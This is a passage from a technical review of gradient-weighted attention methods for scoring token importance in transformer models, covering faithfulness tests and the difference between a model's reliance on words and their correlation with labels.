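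The first version, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020), multiplied the gradient by a relevance score for each attention weight instead of by the weight itself. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, keeping the total constant. This procedure requires special code for every type of layer.

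Three months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance score with the plain attention weight. For each layer $l$, they average the positive products over the $H$ heads:

$$\bar A^{(l)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(A^{lh}\odot \nabla A^{lh}\right)^{+}$$

Here $\nabla A$ is the matrix of attention gradients, $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative entries to zero. Because attention weights are never negative, these are the same positive products that Grad-SAM uses. The difference lies in how the method combines the layers. It keeps a matrix $R$ in which the entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much token $j$ has contributed to the vector at position $i$ so far. Before the first layer, each position contains only its own token, so $R$ starts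 as the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each layer then updates it:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A^{(l)} R$$

The first term on the right stands for the skip connection, which passes on what is already there, and the second for what the heads add. After two layers,

$$R = I + \bar A^{(1)} + \bar A^{(2)} + \bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)}$$

The last term covers indirect routes, such as from "not" to "good" in the first layer and from "good" to the classification token in the second. The row of $R$ for the classification token gives the final scores.

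Dropping the relevance scores made little difference. Chefer and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs by masking patches in order of relevance and recording the area under the accuracy curve. When they masked the most relevant patches first, where lower is better, the area was 17.0 with layer-wise relevance propagation and 17.3 without it. When they masked the least relevant patches first, where higher is better, it was 54.2 with propagation and 54.6 without. They conclude that the simpler rule is sufficient.

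The update rule follows less closely from the derivation than the product of attention and gradient does. Suppose only information about "not" reaches the output. In the first layer, the position of "good" gives "not" a weight of 0.5, and in the second, the classification token gives "good" a weight of 0.4. If the information about "not" has a value of 2 for the logit, the output is $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 0.4$. Setting either weight to zero would remove all of this output, so both products are 0.4. Grad-SAM's sum therefore gives "not" and "good" equal scores, which add up to twice the output (before dividing by a constant). Chefer's rule gives "good" 0.4 but "not" only $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, because the first layer's gradient already includes the second layer's effect and multiplying by the second layer's product counts it again.

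In this example, both methods credit "good" with information that came from "not", and Chefer's rule ranks "good" above "not". The final numbers are best read as a ranking of candidates, since they don't divide the output among the tokens. Qiang and colleagues, whose score also uses the vector at each position and its gradient, report that the score worked better when they added across layers than when they multiplied.

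Another option is to use only the weights that the classification token gives to the other tokens. Eggen and colleagues try this as one way to calculate Shapley values from positive products. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory that assigns each player the average of what they add to every possible group. In this version, a group's value is the sum of its members' products, so the Shapley calculation returns each token's own product unchanged.

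Layers also differ in how informative they are. In 2020, Chefer and colleagues compared the full method with versions that used a single layer. When they masked the most relevant patches first, the area under the accuracy curve rose from 17.0 with the full method to 18.0 with only the layer closest to the output, and to 27.3 with only a layer close to the input. These results come from images, and the differences between layers may not be the same for text.

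### Positive, signed and absolute gradients

The positive-only, signed and absolute scores can all be calculated from two sums. Let $P_j$ be the sum of token $j$'s positive products over heads, layers and positions, and let $M_j$ be the absolute value of the sum of its negative ones. The positive-only score is $P_j$, the signed score is $P_j - M_j$, and the absolute score is $P_j + M_j$. A token that raises the logit by 0.5 through one head and lowers it by 0.5 through another has a positive-only score of 0.5, a signed score of 0 and an absolute score of 1.

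Cui and colleagues investigated why almost everyone used positive gradients. They suspected that researchers had partly inherited the choice from Chefer and colleagues' work. They compared all three versions on vision transformers, using a variant of the same propagation rule. Absolute gradients highlighted the objects in an image but didn't distinguish which patches belonged to which class.

Signed gradients did badly on images with a single object and well on images with two. When a photograph showed two animals of different species, the signed version gave positive scores to the animal whose class was being explained and negative scores to the other, with less noise in the background. The positive-only version often gave both animals positive scores. Cui and colleagues attribute the poor single-object results to the number of other classes. In a model with 1,000 classes, the evidence could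 favor any of 999 others, and their combined effect has no clear meaning.

A numerical comparison of the signed and positive-only versions used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each joined to a picture of a zebra. The two versions performed about equally when the highest-scoring patches were masked first, but the signed version was clearly better when the lowest-scoring patches were masked first. This was because it ranked the zebra lowest, and removing the zebra helped the model recognise the other object.

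In Barkan and colleagues' experiments, signed gradients did much worse than positive ones on sentiment, by 20.6 points of F1 on IMDB. They might have been expected to work well, because a film review resembles the images with two objects: it often contains both praise and criticism, and the classifier has only two labels. Cui and colleagues didn't test text, and the two studies also differ in the type of model and in how they combine the layers, so it isn't clear which difference accounts for the conflict.

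Qiang and colleagues keep the sign for a different reason. They want a score to show both how strongly a token affects the output and in which direction. Their method multiplies the vector at each position by its gradient and then by the attention weight, averages over heads and sums over layers, without discarding negative values.

The positive-only rule also has a weakness that follows from the softmax. If every contribution in the one-head example were lower by 5, "not" would contribute −9, "good" −3, "Spielberg" −4.5 and the full stop −5. Adding a constant to all of a head's value vectors can have this effect. The output would fall from 0.20 to −4.80, and every product would be negative, so the positive-only rule would give all four tokens a score of zero. But removing any one token and rescaling the remaining weights would change the output by exactly as much as it did before the shift,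 because only the difference $v_j - y$ matters. The sign of a gradient therefore depends partly on arbitrary details of how the model stores its information.

For classifiers with two labels, a practical solution is to report $P_j$ and $M_j$ separately. This takes no extra passes through the model, since the negative gradients for "positive minus negative" are the positive gradients for "negative minus positive". In the one-head example, "good" would have 0.5 on the supporting side and "not" 0.4 on the opposing side, so a screen for important words would catch both. Reporting both values would still not solve the problem of the shifted contributions.

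### Models that read from left to right

In GPT-type models, the calculation starts from a logit at the last position or from the difference between two logits there, such as those for the answer options "A" and "B" in Eshuijs and colleagues' prompts.

Summing the products takes more care in a model with causal attention than in BERT. In a 100-token input, the first token can receive attention from all 100 positions, but the last can receive it only from itself. A sum over all positions therefore includes more terms for early tokens, which can inflate their scores. Many methods avoid this by using only the attention from the last position.

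*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with models that answer questions about images. At each layer, it converts the vector at the last position into a provisional logit for the chosen word, as if the model ended there. It then takes the gradient of that logit with respect to the same layer's attention weights. Attention from other positions in that layer doesn't affect this logit, so leaving it out loses nothing within the layer, but it does miss indirect routes. If an earlier layer has copied information from "not" to "good", the method attributes the effect of that information entirely to the last position's attention to "good".

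Huang and Chan developed a version called Grad-ELLM for Llama and Mistral, two families of language models. For each token and layer, it calculates

$$H_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \lambda_i \sum_c \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_c}\,v_{ic}\right)$$

where $c$ runs over the entries of the vectors. By the chain rule, the sum is the attention gradient. If $\lambda_i$ were the attention weight, this would be exactly the positive product for the last position. Huang and Chan instead use the comparison between query and key, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, because softmax often concentrates nearly all the weight on a few tokens. The change spreads the scores more evenly, but they no longer estimate the effect of setting an attention weight to zero, and a token that the model almost ignored can receive a considerable score.

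In one example from the Grad-ELLM paper, a long negative review contains the phrase "very little positive". Grad-ELLM ranked the whole phrase among the top 10 per cent of tokens, whereas other methods tended to pick only "positive" or a neighbouring word.

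## Whether gradient-weighted attention finds the tokens a model uses

Highlighting "very little positive" is a convincing explanation of a negative prediction, but it would look just as convincing if the model had relied on something else. Researchers therefore edit the text and record how the model's output changes. Importance scores are faithful to the extent that they match these changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

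The usual tests of faithfulness are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the model's output when a researcher removes the highest-scoring tokens. Sufficiency is the average fall when the researcher keeps those tokens and removes the rest. Eggen and colleagues define them as

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{b\in B}\bigl[f(x)-f(x\setminus r_b)\bigr]$$

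$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{b\in B}\bigl[f(x)-f(r_b)\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the model's output for the label under study, $r_b$ is the $b$ per cent of tokens with the highest scores, and $B$ contains the percentages 0, 10, 20 and 50. Faithful scores produce high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Barkan and colleagues used the same logic to test Grad-SAM. Masking the top 20 per cent of tokens tests comprehensiveness, and masking the rest tests sufficiency.

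The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests can disagree. Suppose a review calls a film "superb", "moving" and "brilliant", and any one of these words is enough for a confident positive prediction. A ranking that puts "superb" first does well on sufficiency because that word alone preserves the prediction, but badly on comprehensiveness because the other two words still support the prediction after "superb" is removed. The reverse can happen with "not good", where removing "not" flips the prediction, but "not" alone may not be enough for a confident negative one.

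### Texts with holes

Removing tokens creates texts unlike those in the model's training data. BERT's pretraining hides at most 15 per cent of the tokens and fine-tuning normally hides none, whereas a sufficiency test that keeps the top 20 per cent hides the other 80. The prediction may then change simply because the input is nonsense. Huang and Chan report the objection that a model is unlikely to process such fragments the way it processes full sentences. This is a bigger problem for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness, because sufficiency tests usually remove more of the text.

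One remedy is to replace tokens with plausible alternatives from a second language model, as ReAGent does in Huang and Chan's comparison. ReAGent took about 17 seconds per film review, compared with 0.3 seconds for a method based on attention gradients. Another remedy is to leave the text intact and stop all attention heads from attending to the chosen tokens, as Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) do in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*.

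Huang and Chan build on a third remedy, a "soft" test by Zhao and Shan. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its importance score and otherwise sets the token's input vector to zero. A token with a score of 0.9 therefore survives in nine out of ten random draws. The test compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{p'_i}\right)^2}$$

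The distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Zhao and Shan measure it relative to the distance produced by blanking the whole text, and they reverse the scale for sufficiency so that higher values are better in both soft tests.

Huang and Chan found that this test favours methods with high average scores, because such methods keep more of the text. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients, an established importance measure, kept 18. Random scores achieved a sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients, and beat every method in the comparison except Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 words.

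The correction raises all the scores in a text to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Squaring scores of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.64 and 0.04, which lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.34 without changing their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. All methods now keep the same expected number of words. However, the texts still contain blanks, and Huang and Chan accept that these inputs may differ from natural ones.

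Even with the correction, most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed that much context or the methods ranked the most important tokens in the wrong order. Distinguishing these explanations requires a known right answer, which can come from, for example, a model fine-tuned with planted tokens.

### Results for fine-tuned classifiers

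Eggen and colleagues made the most directly relevant comparison, using BERT models fine-tuned on film-review sentences (SST), whole reviews (IMDB) and news topics (AG News). Their comparison included SHAP, a widely used method that estimates Shapley values from the model's predictions. SHAP has to run the model many times per text, whereas gradient-weighted attention needs one forward and one backward pass.

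| Score | SST: compr. | SST: suff. | IMDB: compr. | IMDB: suff. | AG News: compr. | AG News: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.296 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.208 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 | 0.191 | 0.115 | 0.229 | 0.086 | 0.201 |
| Positive products from the classification token | 0.227 | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.170 |
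| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.163 | 0.160 |

Using only the products for attention from the classification token worked better than Grad-SAM's sum over all positions on every dataset, and it doubled comprehensiveness on IMDB. Eggen and colleagues present these products as Shapley values. On IMDB, Grad-SAM had lower comprehensiveness than even the classification token's attention without gradients. Grad-SAM probably did worse because sums over all positions also credit tokens for exchanging information with each other, which may matter little to the prediction.

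With the better choice of positions, gradient-weighted attention came close to SHAP. SHAP had better sufficiency on all three datasets, although the difference on SST is within the margin of error. Gradient-weighted attention had a large lead in comprehensiveness on IMDB, perhaps partly because Eggen and colleagues ranked tokens by the absolute size of their scores. SHAP's top tokens can therefore include words that oppose the prediction, which positive products leave out, and removing those words raises the output.

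Two methods can have similar averages and still produce different lists of words. For sentences of up to 15 tokens, Eggen and colleagues could calculate exact Shapley values from the model's predictions, and they found that a token's attention-based score didn't necessarily match its Shapley value. The choice of method will therefore probably affect which words are on a shortlist.

### Results for larger language models

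The evidence is weaker for GPT-type models. Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM, their version of gradient-weighted attention, on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They prompted these models to classify reviews, answer yes-or-no questions and write open-ended text, rather than fine-tuning them for a single outcome.

On the corrected comprehensiveness test, Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models. It scored 0.919 on Llama and 0.520 on Mistral, compared with 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores. Its lead on Llama depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 2.398. (Values above 1 are possible because removing some tokens can change the output more than blanking the whole text.) Across the other four datasets, its Llama average is 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 for raw attention from the last layer.

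Huang and Chan chose the number of layers in Grad-ELLM separately for each dataset and model, using the same tests they used to compare the methods, while most competing methods ran with default settings. Grad-ELLM's small leads may reflect this advantage. No method was clearly best on sufficiency, and Grad-ELLM scored slightly worse than raw attention on that measure for both models.

In a further experiment, Huang and Chan replaced Grad-ELLM's rescaled attention weights with ordinary ones, which made the score an exact positive product of attention and gradient. They removed tokens in steps of 5 per cent, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded how often the prediction flipped. They then added tokens to an empty text in the same order. A good ranking gives a high average flip rate during removal and a low one during addition.

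| Score | Llama: removal | Llama: addition | Mistral: removal | Mistral: addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| Positive product | 0.284 | 0.158 | 0.270 | 0.176 |

The product was clearly better than random scores, but raw attention did better in three of the four comparisons. The advantage of gradients in BERT classifiers may therefore not extend to larger models.

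Attention sinks may explain part of this reversal. When Cunningham and Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, language models collapsed as soon as the most-attended tokens were taken out. Sinks can therefore cause a large effect in a removal test, even though they are useless on a shortlist of words that might affect an outcome.

Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weights correct for attention sinks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 71 per cent of the attention on average but accounted for only 14 per cent of the contribution to the layers' output. For the remaining tokens, attention alone explained 45 per cent of the variance in contribution, while attention multiplied by direction explained 83 per cent.

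Contribution weights resemble gradient-weighted attention. If $a_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the value vector after the head's output matrix, $o$ the output of the attention layer and $y$ the logit, the two scores are

$$\frac{a_j\,v_j\cdot o}{\lVert o\rVert^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_j\,v_j\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial o}$$

The contribution weight is high if the token pushes in the same direction as the layer's overall output, whereas the gradient version is high if the token pushes in the direction that raises the logit. In a sentiment classifier, much of a layer's output might concern grammar, and the tokens that supplied this information would get high contribution weights even if it had no effect on the label. The gradient is therefore better suited to explaining a specific outcome, at least in principle. Cunningham and Cirone compared their measure only with others based on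 attention, so their results don't show which of the two is more faithful.

### Learning how far to trust each head

Attention with Attribution would be a natural name for the approach of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, but they call it Attribution with Attention, or AT2. It replaces gradients with a fixed coefficient for each head. The score of token $j$ is

$$\tau_j=\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\theta_{lh}\,A^{lh}_j$$

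where $A^{lh}_j$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the token, averaged over the positions where the model writes its answer. The coefficients $\theta_{lh}$ come from ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples, hid a random half of the tokens 32 times in each, and recorded the probability of the original answer. They then chose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens predicted these probabilities as well as possible.

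Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, compared with about 358,000 for removing each word in turn from 2,000 IMDB reviews of average length. After training, scoring a new text with AT2 is more than twice as fast as a forward pass and eight times as fast as a backward pass.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences and measuring the fall in the answer's log-probability. They also hid random sets of tokens and checked whether sets with higher total scores had larger effects, which tests the scores of all tokens, not only the highest. On both tests, AT2 consistently beat average attention and a method based on gradients with respect to the input vectors. It performed about as well as methods that run many ablations on each new text. Coefficients learned from general examples worked almost as well as those learned from the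 task itself.

These results show that attention weights can be informative once ablations have revealed which heads matter. The comparison didn't include gradient-weighted attention, so the results don't show that AT2 is better. They also concern generated answers, not fine-tuned classifiers. Because attention weights have no sign, a head that attends equally to "good" and "dreadful" gives both words the same AT2 score.

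### Forcing heads to attend

In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) tested attention gradients by increasing attention instead of removing information from the model. They studied translations that depend on an earlier sentence. For example, the English "it" becomes "er" in German if it refers to a key and "sie" if it refers to a lamp. The model passes a test item if it gives the correct translation a higher probability than versions with a wrong word.

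Maka and colleagues scored pairs of a head and a relation rather than individual tokens. One such pair is a particular head's attention from the German pronoun to the noun it stands for. EuroLLM 1.7B, one of their four models, has 384 heads, which gives 3,840 pairs for ten relations. For each pair, they forced the head to give 99 per cent of its attention to the chosen token and measured the change in accuracy over the whole test set. They checked the gradients against these measured changes.

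To obtain the gradients, they backpropagated a loss to the attention weights. Their preferred loss compares the probability of the correct word $c$ with that of the most probable wrong word $w_i$:

$$\mathcal L=\max\bigl(0,\ \max_i P(w_i)-P(c)\bigr)$$

The loss is zero whenever the model is right, so only mistakes affect the gradients. For each pair, Maka and colleagues averaged the gradients over all examples, without multiplying them by the attention weights. This suits their purpose, because the product would be close to zero for a head that currently ignores the noun but would help by attending to it.

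Each ranking's score is its average precision, which is 1 if all the pairs that significantly improve accuracy come before all the others. The table gives the results for English-to-German pronouns.

| Loss | EuroLLM 1.7B | EuroLLM 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the correct word | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| Correct minus wrong word, all examples | 0.423 | 0.370 | 0.513 | 0.376 |
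| Correct minus wrong word, mistakes only | 0.536 | 0.561 | 0.584 | 0.451 |

Log-likelihood almost completely failed, probably because a change can make "er" more probable without making it more probable than "sie", for instance by favouring pronouns in general. This problem can arise in GPT-type models that choose their answer from the entire vocabulary, which is another reason to explain the difference between two logits. It doesn't arise in a classifier with only two labels, because raising the probability of one label lowers that of the other.

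The gradients were accurate enough that Maka and colleagues needed to test only the top 3 per cent of pairs by intervention, which cut computation by over 96 per cent. For EuroLLM 9B on German pronouns, the time fell from 5,824 to 175 GPU hours. This let them cover 50 combinations of model, language and type of ambiguity. Some heads improved accuracy for several relations and languages, although the results for formality and noun endings weren't statistically significant.

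The gradients were less reliable as a measure of effect size. On EuroLLM 1.7B, the correlation between gradient and change in accuracy was 0.70 among pairs where forced attention helped, but only 0.28 over all pairs. Maka and colleagues attribute the difference to the softmax. When more attention to one token does harm, it is often because another token receives less, and the gradient for a single weight doesn't include that effect.

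Average attention was a much worse guide, with a correlation of 0.05 over all pairs. One head gave high attention from the German pronoun to the English one, but setting this attention anywhere from 1 to 99 per cent hardly affected accuracy. Maka and colleagues suspect that other heads serve the same function. The attention a head gives to a relation therefore may not reflect how much the model's performance depends on it.

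In individual examples, the gradients changed irregularly as a head's attention changed, but their average over the dataset changed steadily in one direction. This is encouraging for an importance screen, which averages scores over many texts, but it is a reason for caution about explanations of single predictions. The study doesn't show that gradients can pick out the important tokens in a text, because the researchers specified the pronoun and the noun in advance.

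### Important tokens with low scores

Leaving an important token off a shortlist is usually worse than including an unimportant one, because ablation can show that the model doesn't use a listed token, but tokens left off the list won't be tested.

Saturation is one cause of missed tokens. It occurs when the output has reached a plateau, so that small changes have no effect although a large one would. Suppose a later part of the network adds up the praise from "superb" and "brilliant" but caps the total at 1:

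$$y=\min(1,\ x_1+x_2)$$

If each word supplies 1, the sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1. The gradient for both words is therefore zero, and so is the product of attention and gradient. Removing either word alone also has no effect, so ablating one token at a time misses them too. Removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients address this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. In the example, both words grow from 0 to 1 together. Each has a gradient of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each receives a score of 0.5. The method needs many gradient calculations and isn't always more faithful. Huang and Chan applied it to the input vectors in a removal test on Llama, where it had an average flip rate of 0.245, compared with 0.284 for the positive product, and took about 20 times as long as Grad-ELLM.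 Eggen and colleagues suggest it could be adapted to attention weights but don't test this.

The softmax can hide important tokens in a similar way. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.476 each to "superb" and "brilliant" and 0.048 to a full stop, with values of 2, 2 and 0. Its output is 1.90. Removing "superb" shifts most of its attention to "brilliant", so the output falls only to 1.82. Removing "brilliant" instead has the same effect, but removing both lowers the output to 0. The two separate effects add up to 0.17, less than a tenth of the joint effect.

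*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this self-repair and reports that it occurred in every input tested, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. The paper's remedy, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), changes the gradients during backpropagation so that they better approximate the effect of altering several attention scores at once. GIM was often more faithful than five other gradient-based methods.

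Gradient-weighted attention avoids the problem within a single head. In the example, the products for "superb" and "brilliant" are 0.95 each, and their sum equals the joint effect. The problem does arise in earlier layers, whose heads help determine how much attention "superb" receives later. Their gradients pass through the later head's softmax, where the gradient with respect to the score of "superb" is only 0.05. This shrinks the products in the earlier heads, so tokens that matter mainly by directing later attention can receive scores that are far too low.

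### Unimportant tokens with high scores

Some information bypasses the attention heads through skip connections and feedforward networks. These paths work on each position separately, so a BERT classifier needs attention to move information from a word to the classification token. But if an early head copies information from "not" to "good", these paths can preserve it there until a late head copies it to the classification token. Gradient-weighted attention then attributes that information to "good".

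This mainly affects scores that use only the attention from the classification token, which were otherwise the best attention-based scores in Eggen and colleagues' comparison. They acknowledge that their method assumes most of the relevant information flows through attention. They think their scores probably differ from Shapley values based on the model's predictions because this assumption fails.

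In GPT-type models, the gradient-weighted attention score may miss the final token altogether. The model makes its prediction at that token's position, so the token can influence the output without passing through any attention weight. This matters if the prompt ends with the input text, but not if it always ends with the same words.

Discarding negative products can also inflate scores, and so can Grad-ELLM's rescaling of attention. Because gradients for single examples can change sign, a high score in one text may result only from the point at which the gradient was taken. Averaging over many texts reduces this last error but not the others, which can recur in every text.

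Comprehensiveness and sufficiency may fail to reveal such mistakes because they measure the effect of a set of tokens as a whole. If the top three tokens are "not", "good" and "Spielberg", removing all three can flip the prediction even if the model doesn't use the director's name. Testing whether the model uses the name requires removing it alone and also together with other high-scoring tokens, because other words may compensate for its absence.

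## How importance to a model differs from correlation with an outcome

Researchers can correlate an outcome with either a token's presence in the texts or the attention the token receives. Neither correlation measures how much a model depends on the token.

### Two correlations with the outcome

The simpler calculation correlates a token's presence with the outcome. If $p_x$ is the share of texts that contain the token, $p_y$ the share with a positive label and $p_{xy}$ the share with both, the correlation is

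$$r=\frac{p_{xy}-p_x\,p_y}{\sqrt{p_x(1-p_x)\,p_y(1-p_y)}}$$

The correlation is 0 if the token is equally common in positive and negative texts, and 1 if it appears in every positive text and no negative one. Suppose half of 1,000 reviews are positive and "Spielberg" appears in 100 reviews, 80 of them positive. The numerator is 0.08 − 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.03, the denominator is 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, and the correlation is 0.2. In a sample of this size, a word unrelated to the verdict would usually have a correlation within about 0.06 of zero.

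Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, count occurrences instead. They subtract a token's occurrences in negative texts from those in positive texts and divide by the total number of tokens in the dataset. If each of the 100 reviews names Spielberg once and the average review has 200 tokens, the result is 60/200,000, or 0.0003. For their graphs they divide by the token's own number of occurrences, which gives 0.6. This changes the ranking. A word that occurs only once, in a positive review, now scores 1 and ranks above "Spielberg", although its $r$ is only 0.03. Wu and colleagues dropped tokens with fewer than 50 occurrences.

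The other calculation correlates the attention a token receives with the outcome. For each text, a researcher records the attention weight on the token, for instance from the classification token and averaged over heads, and then correlates these weights with the labels. If the researcher counts texts without the token as zero, the result may repeat the correlation for presence. A model that gave "Spielberg" a weight of 0.05 wherever it appeared would again produce a correlation of 0.2, whether or not the name affected its predictions. If the researcher leaves those texts out, the weight is always 0.05 and the correlation is undefined.

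Attention can also vary with the outcome for reasons unrelated to the token. Suppose every positive review has 100 tokens, every negative review has 200, and an attention head weights all tokens equally. A full stop that occurs once in each review gets a weight of 0.01 in positive reviews and 0.005 in negative ones. Its attention weight therefore has a correlation of 1 with a positive verdict, even though its presence is uncorrelated with the verdict.

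Calculating either correlation requires labels for many texts, because the label of a single text can't be compared with anything. An attention gradient can be calculated from the model and one text.

| Measure | Texts needed | Labels needed | Model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of token presence with the outcome | many | yes | no |
| Correlation of attention received with the outcome | many | yes | yes |
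| Attention gradient | one | no | yes |

Labels shaped the model during fine-tuning, but the gradient calculation doesn't use them. The researcher has to choose which logit to explain and doesn't need to know the correct answer.

### "Not": important but uncorrelated

In a collection with equal numbers of four short reviews, "good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative. "Not" appears in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so $p_{xy}$ and $p_x p_y$ are both 0.25 and the correlation is zero. But deleting "not" turns "not good" into "good" and "not bad" into "bad", so a model that classifies all four reviews correctly must change its prediction in both cases.

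"Good" and "bad" also have zero correlation with the label here. Counting each word separately therefore doesn't help predict the labels, even though the words together determine every one. Counting pairs of words would help, since "not good" appears only in negative reviews and has a correlation of −0.58 with a positive label. But a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has about 450 million pairs, and testing them all would produce many correlations that are due to chance.

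Importance scores can miss "not" in a similar way if researchers average them carelessly. The product of attention to "not" and its gradient for the "positive" logit should be negative in "not good" and positive in "not bad", so the scores cancel out when averaged with their signs. Researchers therefore have to average absolute scores or keep the supporting and opposing products separate.

Real text rarely has perfect balance of this kind. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) analyses a small grammar that generates sentences such as "the pizza was delicious" and "the pizza wasn't disappointing". One parameter sets how often positive sentences avoid negation, and another does the same for negative sentences. Negation and the adjective are both uncorrelated with the label only if each parameter is exactly one half. A larger grammar would require more such coincidences, so Eisenstein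 expects nearly every word in real data to correlate at least slightly with the label.

A word's correlation with the verdict depends on how people write. If 80 per cent of both positive and negative reviewers avoid negation, "good" appears in 80 per cent of the positive reviews and 20 per cent of the negative ones. Its correlation is 0.6, while that of "not" is zero. If the positive reviewers keep this habit but 80 per cent of the negative ones write "not good" instead of "bad", the correlation of "good" drops to zero and that of "not" drops to −0.6. The words mean the same thing in both collections, and deleting "not" has the same effect on the verdict.

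Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to describe words that correlate with a label. The probability of necessity is the chance that a text's label would change if the word were replaced with another that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text without the label would give it that label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. A negation word often has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, because its effect depends on what it negates.

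These probabilities describe the true label, whereas importance describes the model's output. A good model should show no importance for a director's name but a lot for "not". Joshi and colleagues found that removing such necessary features from a model's internal vectors considerably harmed its performance. A high importance score for an uncorrelated word is therefore no reason to doubt the score or the model.

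### "Spielberg": correlated, with or without importance

With a correlation of 0.2, "Spielberg" would probably pass a correlation screen. But suppose the 80 favourable reviews also contain words such as "good" and "moving", and the 20 unfavourable ones contain "dull" and "disappointing". A model that uses these words correctly gains nothing from also using the name. If it doesn't use the name, removing the name changes no prediction, so the name's importance is zero even though its correlation is still 0.2.

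Eisenstein's grammar contains a similar case, in which reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. If the wording always matches the label, the correlation between "pizza" and a positive label equals a parameter $\alpha$, which can range from −1 to 1. However large $\alpha$ is, replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment. Eisenstein considers such correlations unreliable because a different group of reviewers could easily reverse them. It is hard to imagine a group that would reverse the correlation between "amazing" and a positive label.

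A second model, fine-tuned on the same 1,000 reviews, might rely on the name. "Spielberg" is four times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so a model that treated the name as independent evidence would add the logarithm of 4, about 1.4, to the difference between the logits. In a lukewarm review with a difference of −1, the name alone would raise the probability of being positive from 27 to 60 per cent and flip the prediction. For this model "Spielberg" is a shortcut, with high importance and a correlation of 0.2. "Good" can have the same importance and correlation, so neither measure distinguishes the shortcut from the word that expresses the verdict.

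Training tends to produce this combination. Wu and colleagues study a simple model with one attention layer, in which each token has a value and the output is the average of these values, weighted by attention. They prove that the first step of training changes the vector $E_s$ of token $s$ approximately as follows:

$$E_s \leftarrow E_s+\frac{\eta}{2}\,\alpha_s\,v$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $v$ is the direction that raises the output, and $\alpha_s$ is their count-based correlation from above (unrelated to Eisenstein's $\alpha$). The update pushes "Spielberg" towards "positive" only because the name appears more often in positive reviews. When Wu and colleagues trained models on IMDB and Yelp reviews, the tokens with the most lopsided frequencies received the highest attention scores.

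The theory assumes that each text contains exactly one token found only under its own label, and that all other tokens are equally frequent under both labels. Those other tokens are termed "irrelevant", which would include "not" in the balanced collection. The one-layer model can't even learn that collection. It must give "good" a positive value and "bad" a negative value to classify those two texts correctly, but then "not" needs a negative value in "not good" and a positive value in "not bad".

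The experiments on real reviews did not test this problem, because Wu and colleagues removed stop-words, the very common words (usually including "not") that text-processing software often discards. They suspect that in deeper models the early layers learn how tokens relate to each other and the later layers classify by the frequencies of the resulting combinations. Such a model could treat "not good" as a unit, so the importance of "not" would no longer follow from its own frequency.

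### Two words that carry the same information

Suppose "Steven" and "Spielberg" always appear together in a set of reviews, and each has a correlation of 0.2 with the verdict. A model can add 1.4 to the logit difference for "Spielberg" and nothing for "Steven", do the reverse, or add 0.7 for each. All three versions make identical predictions on every review, but they give the two words different importance. The correlations therefore don't determine how much a model relies on each word.

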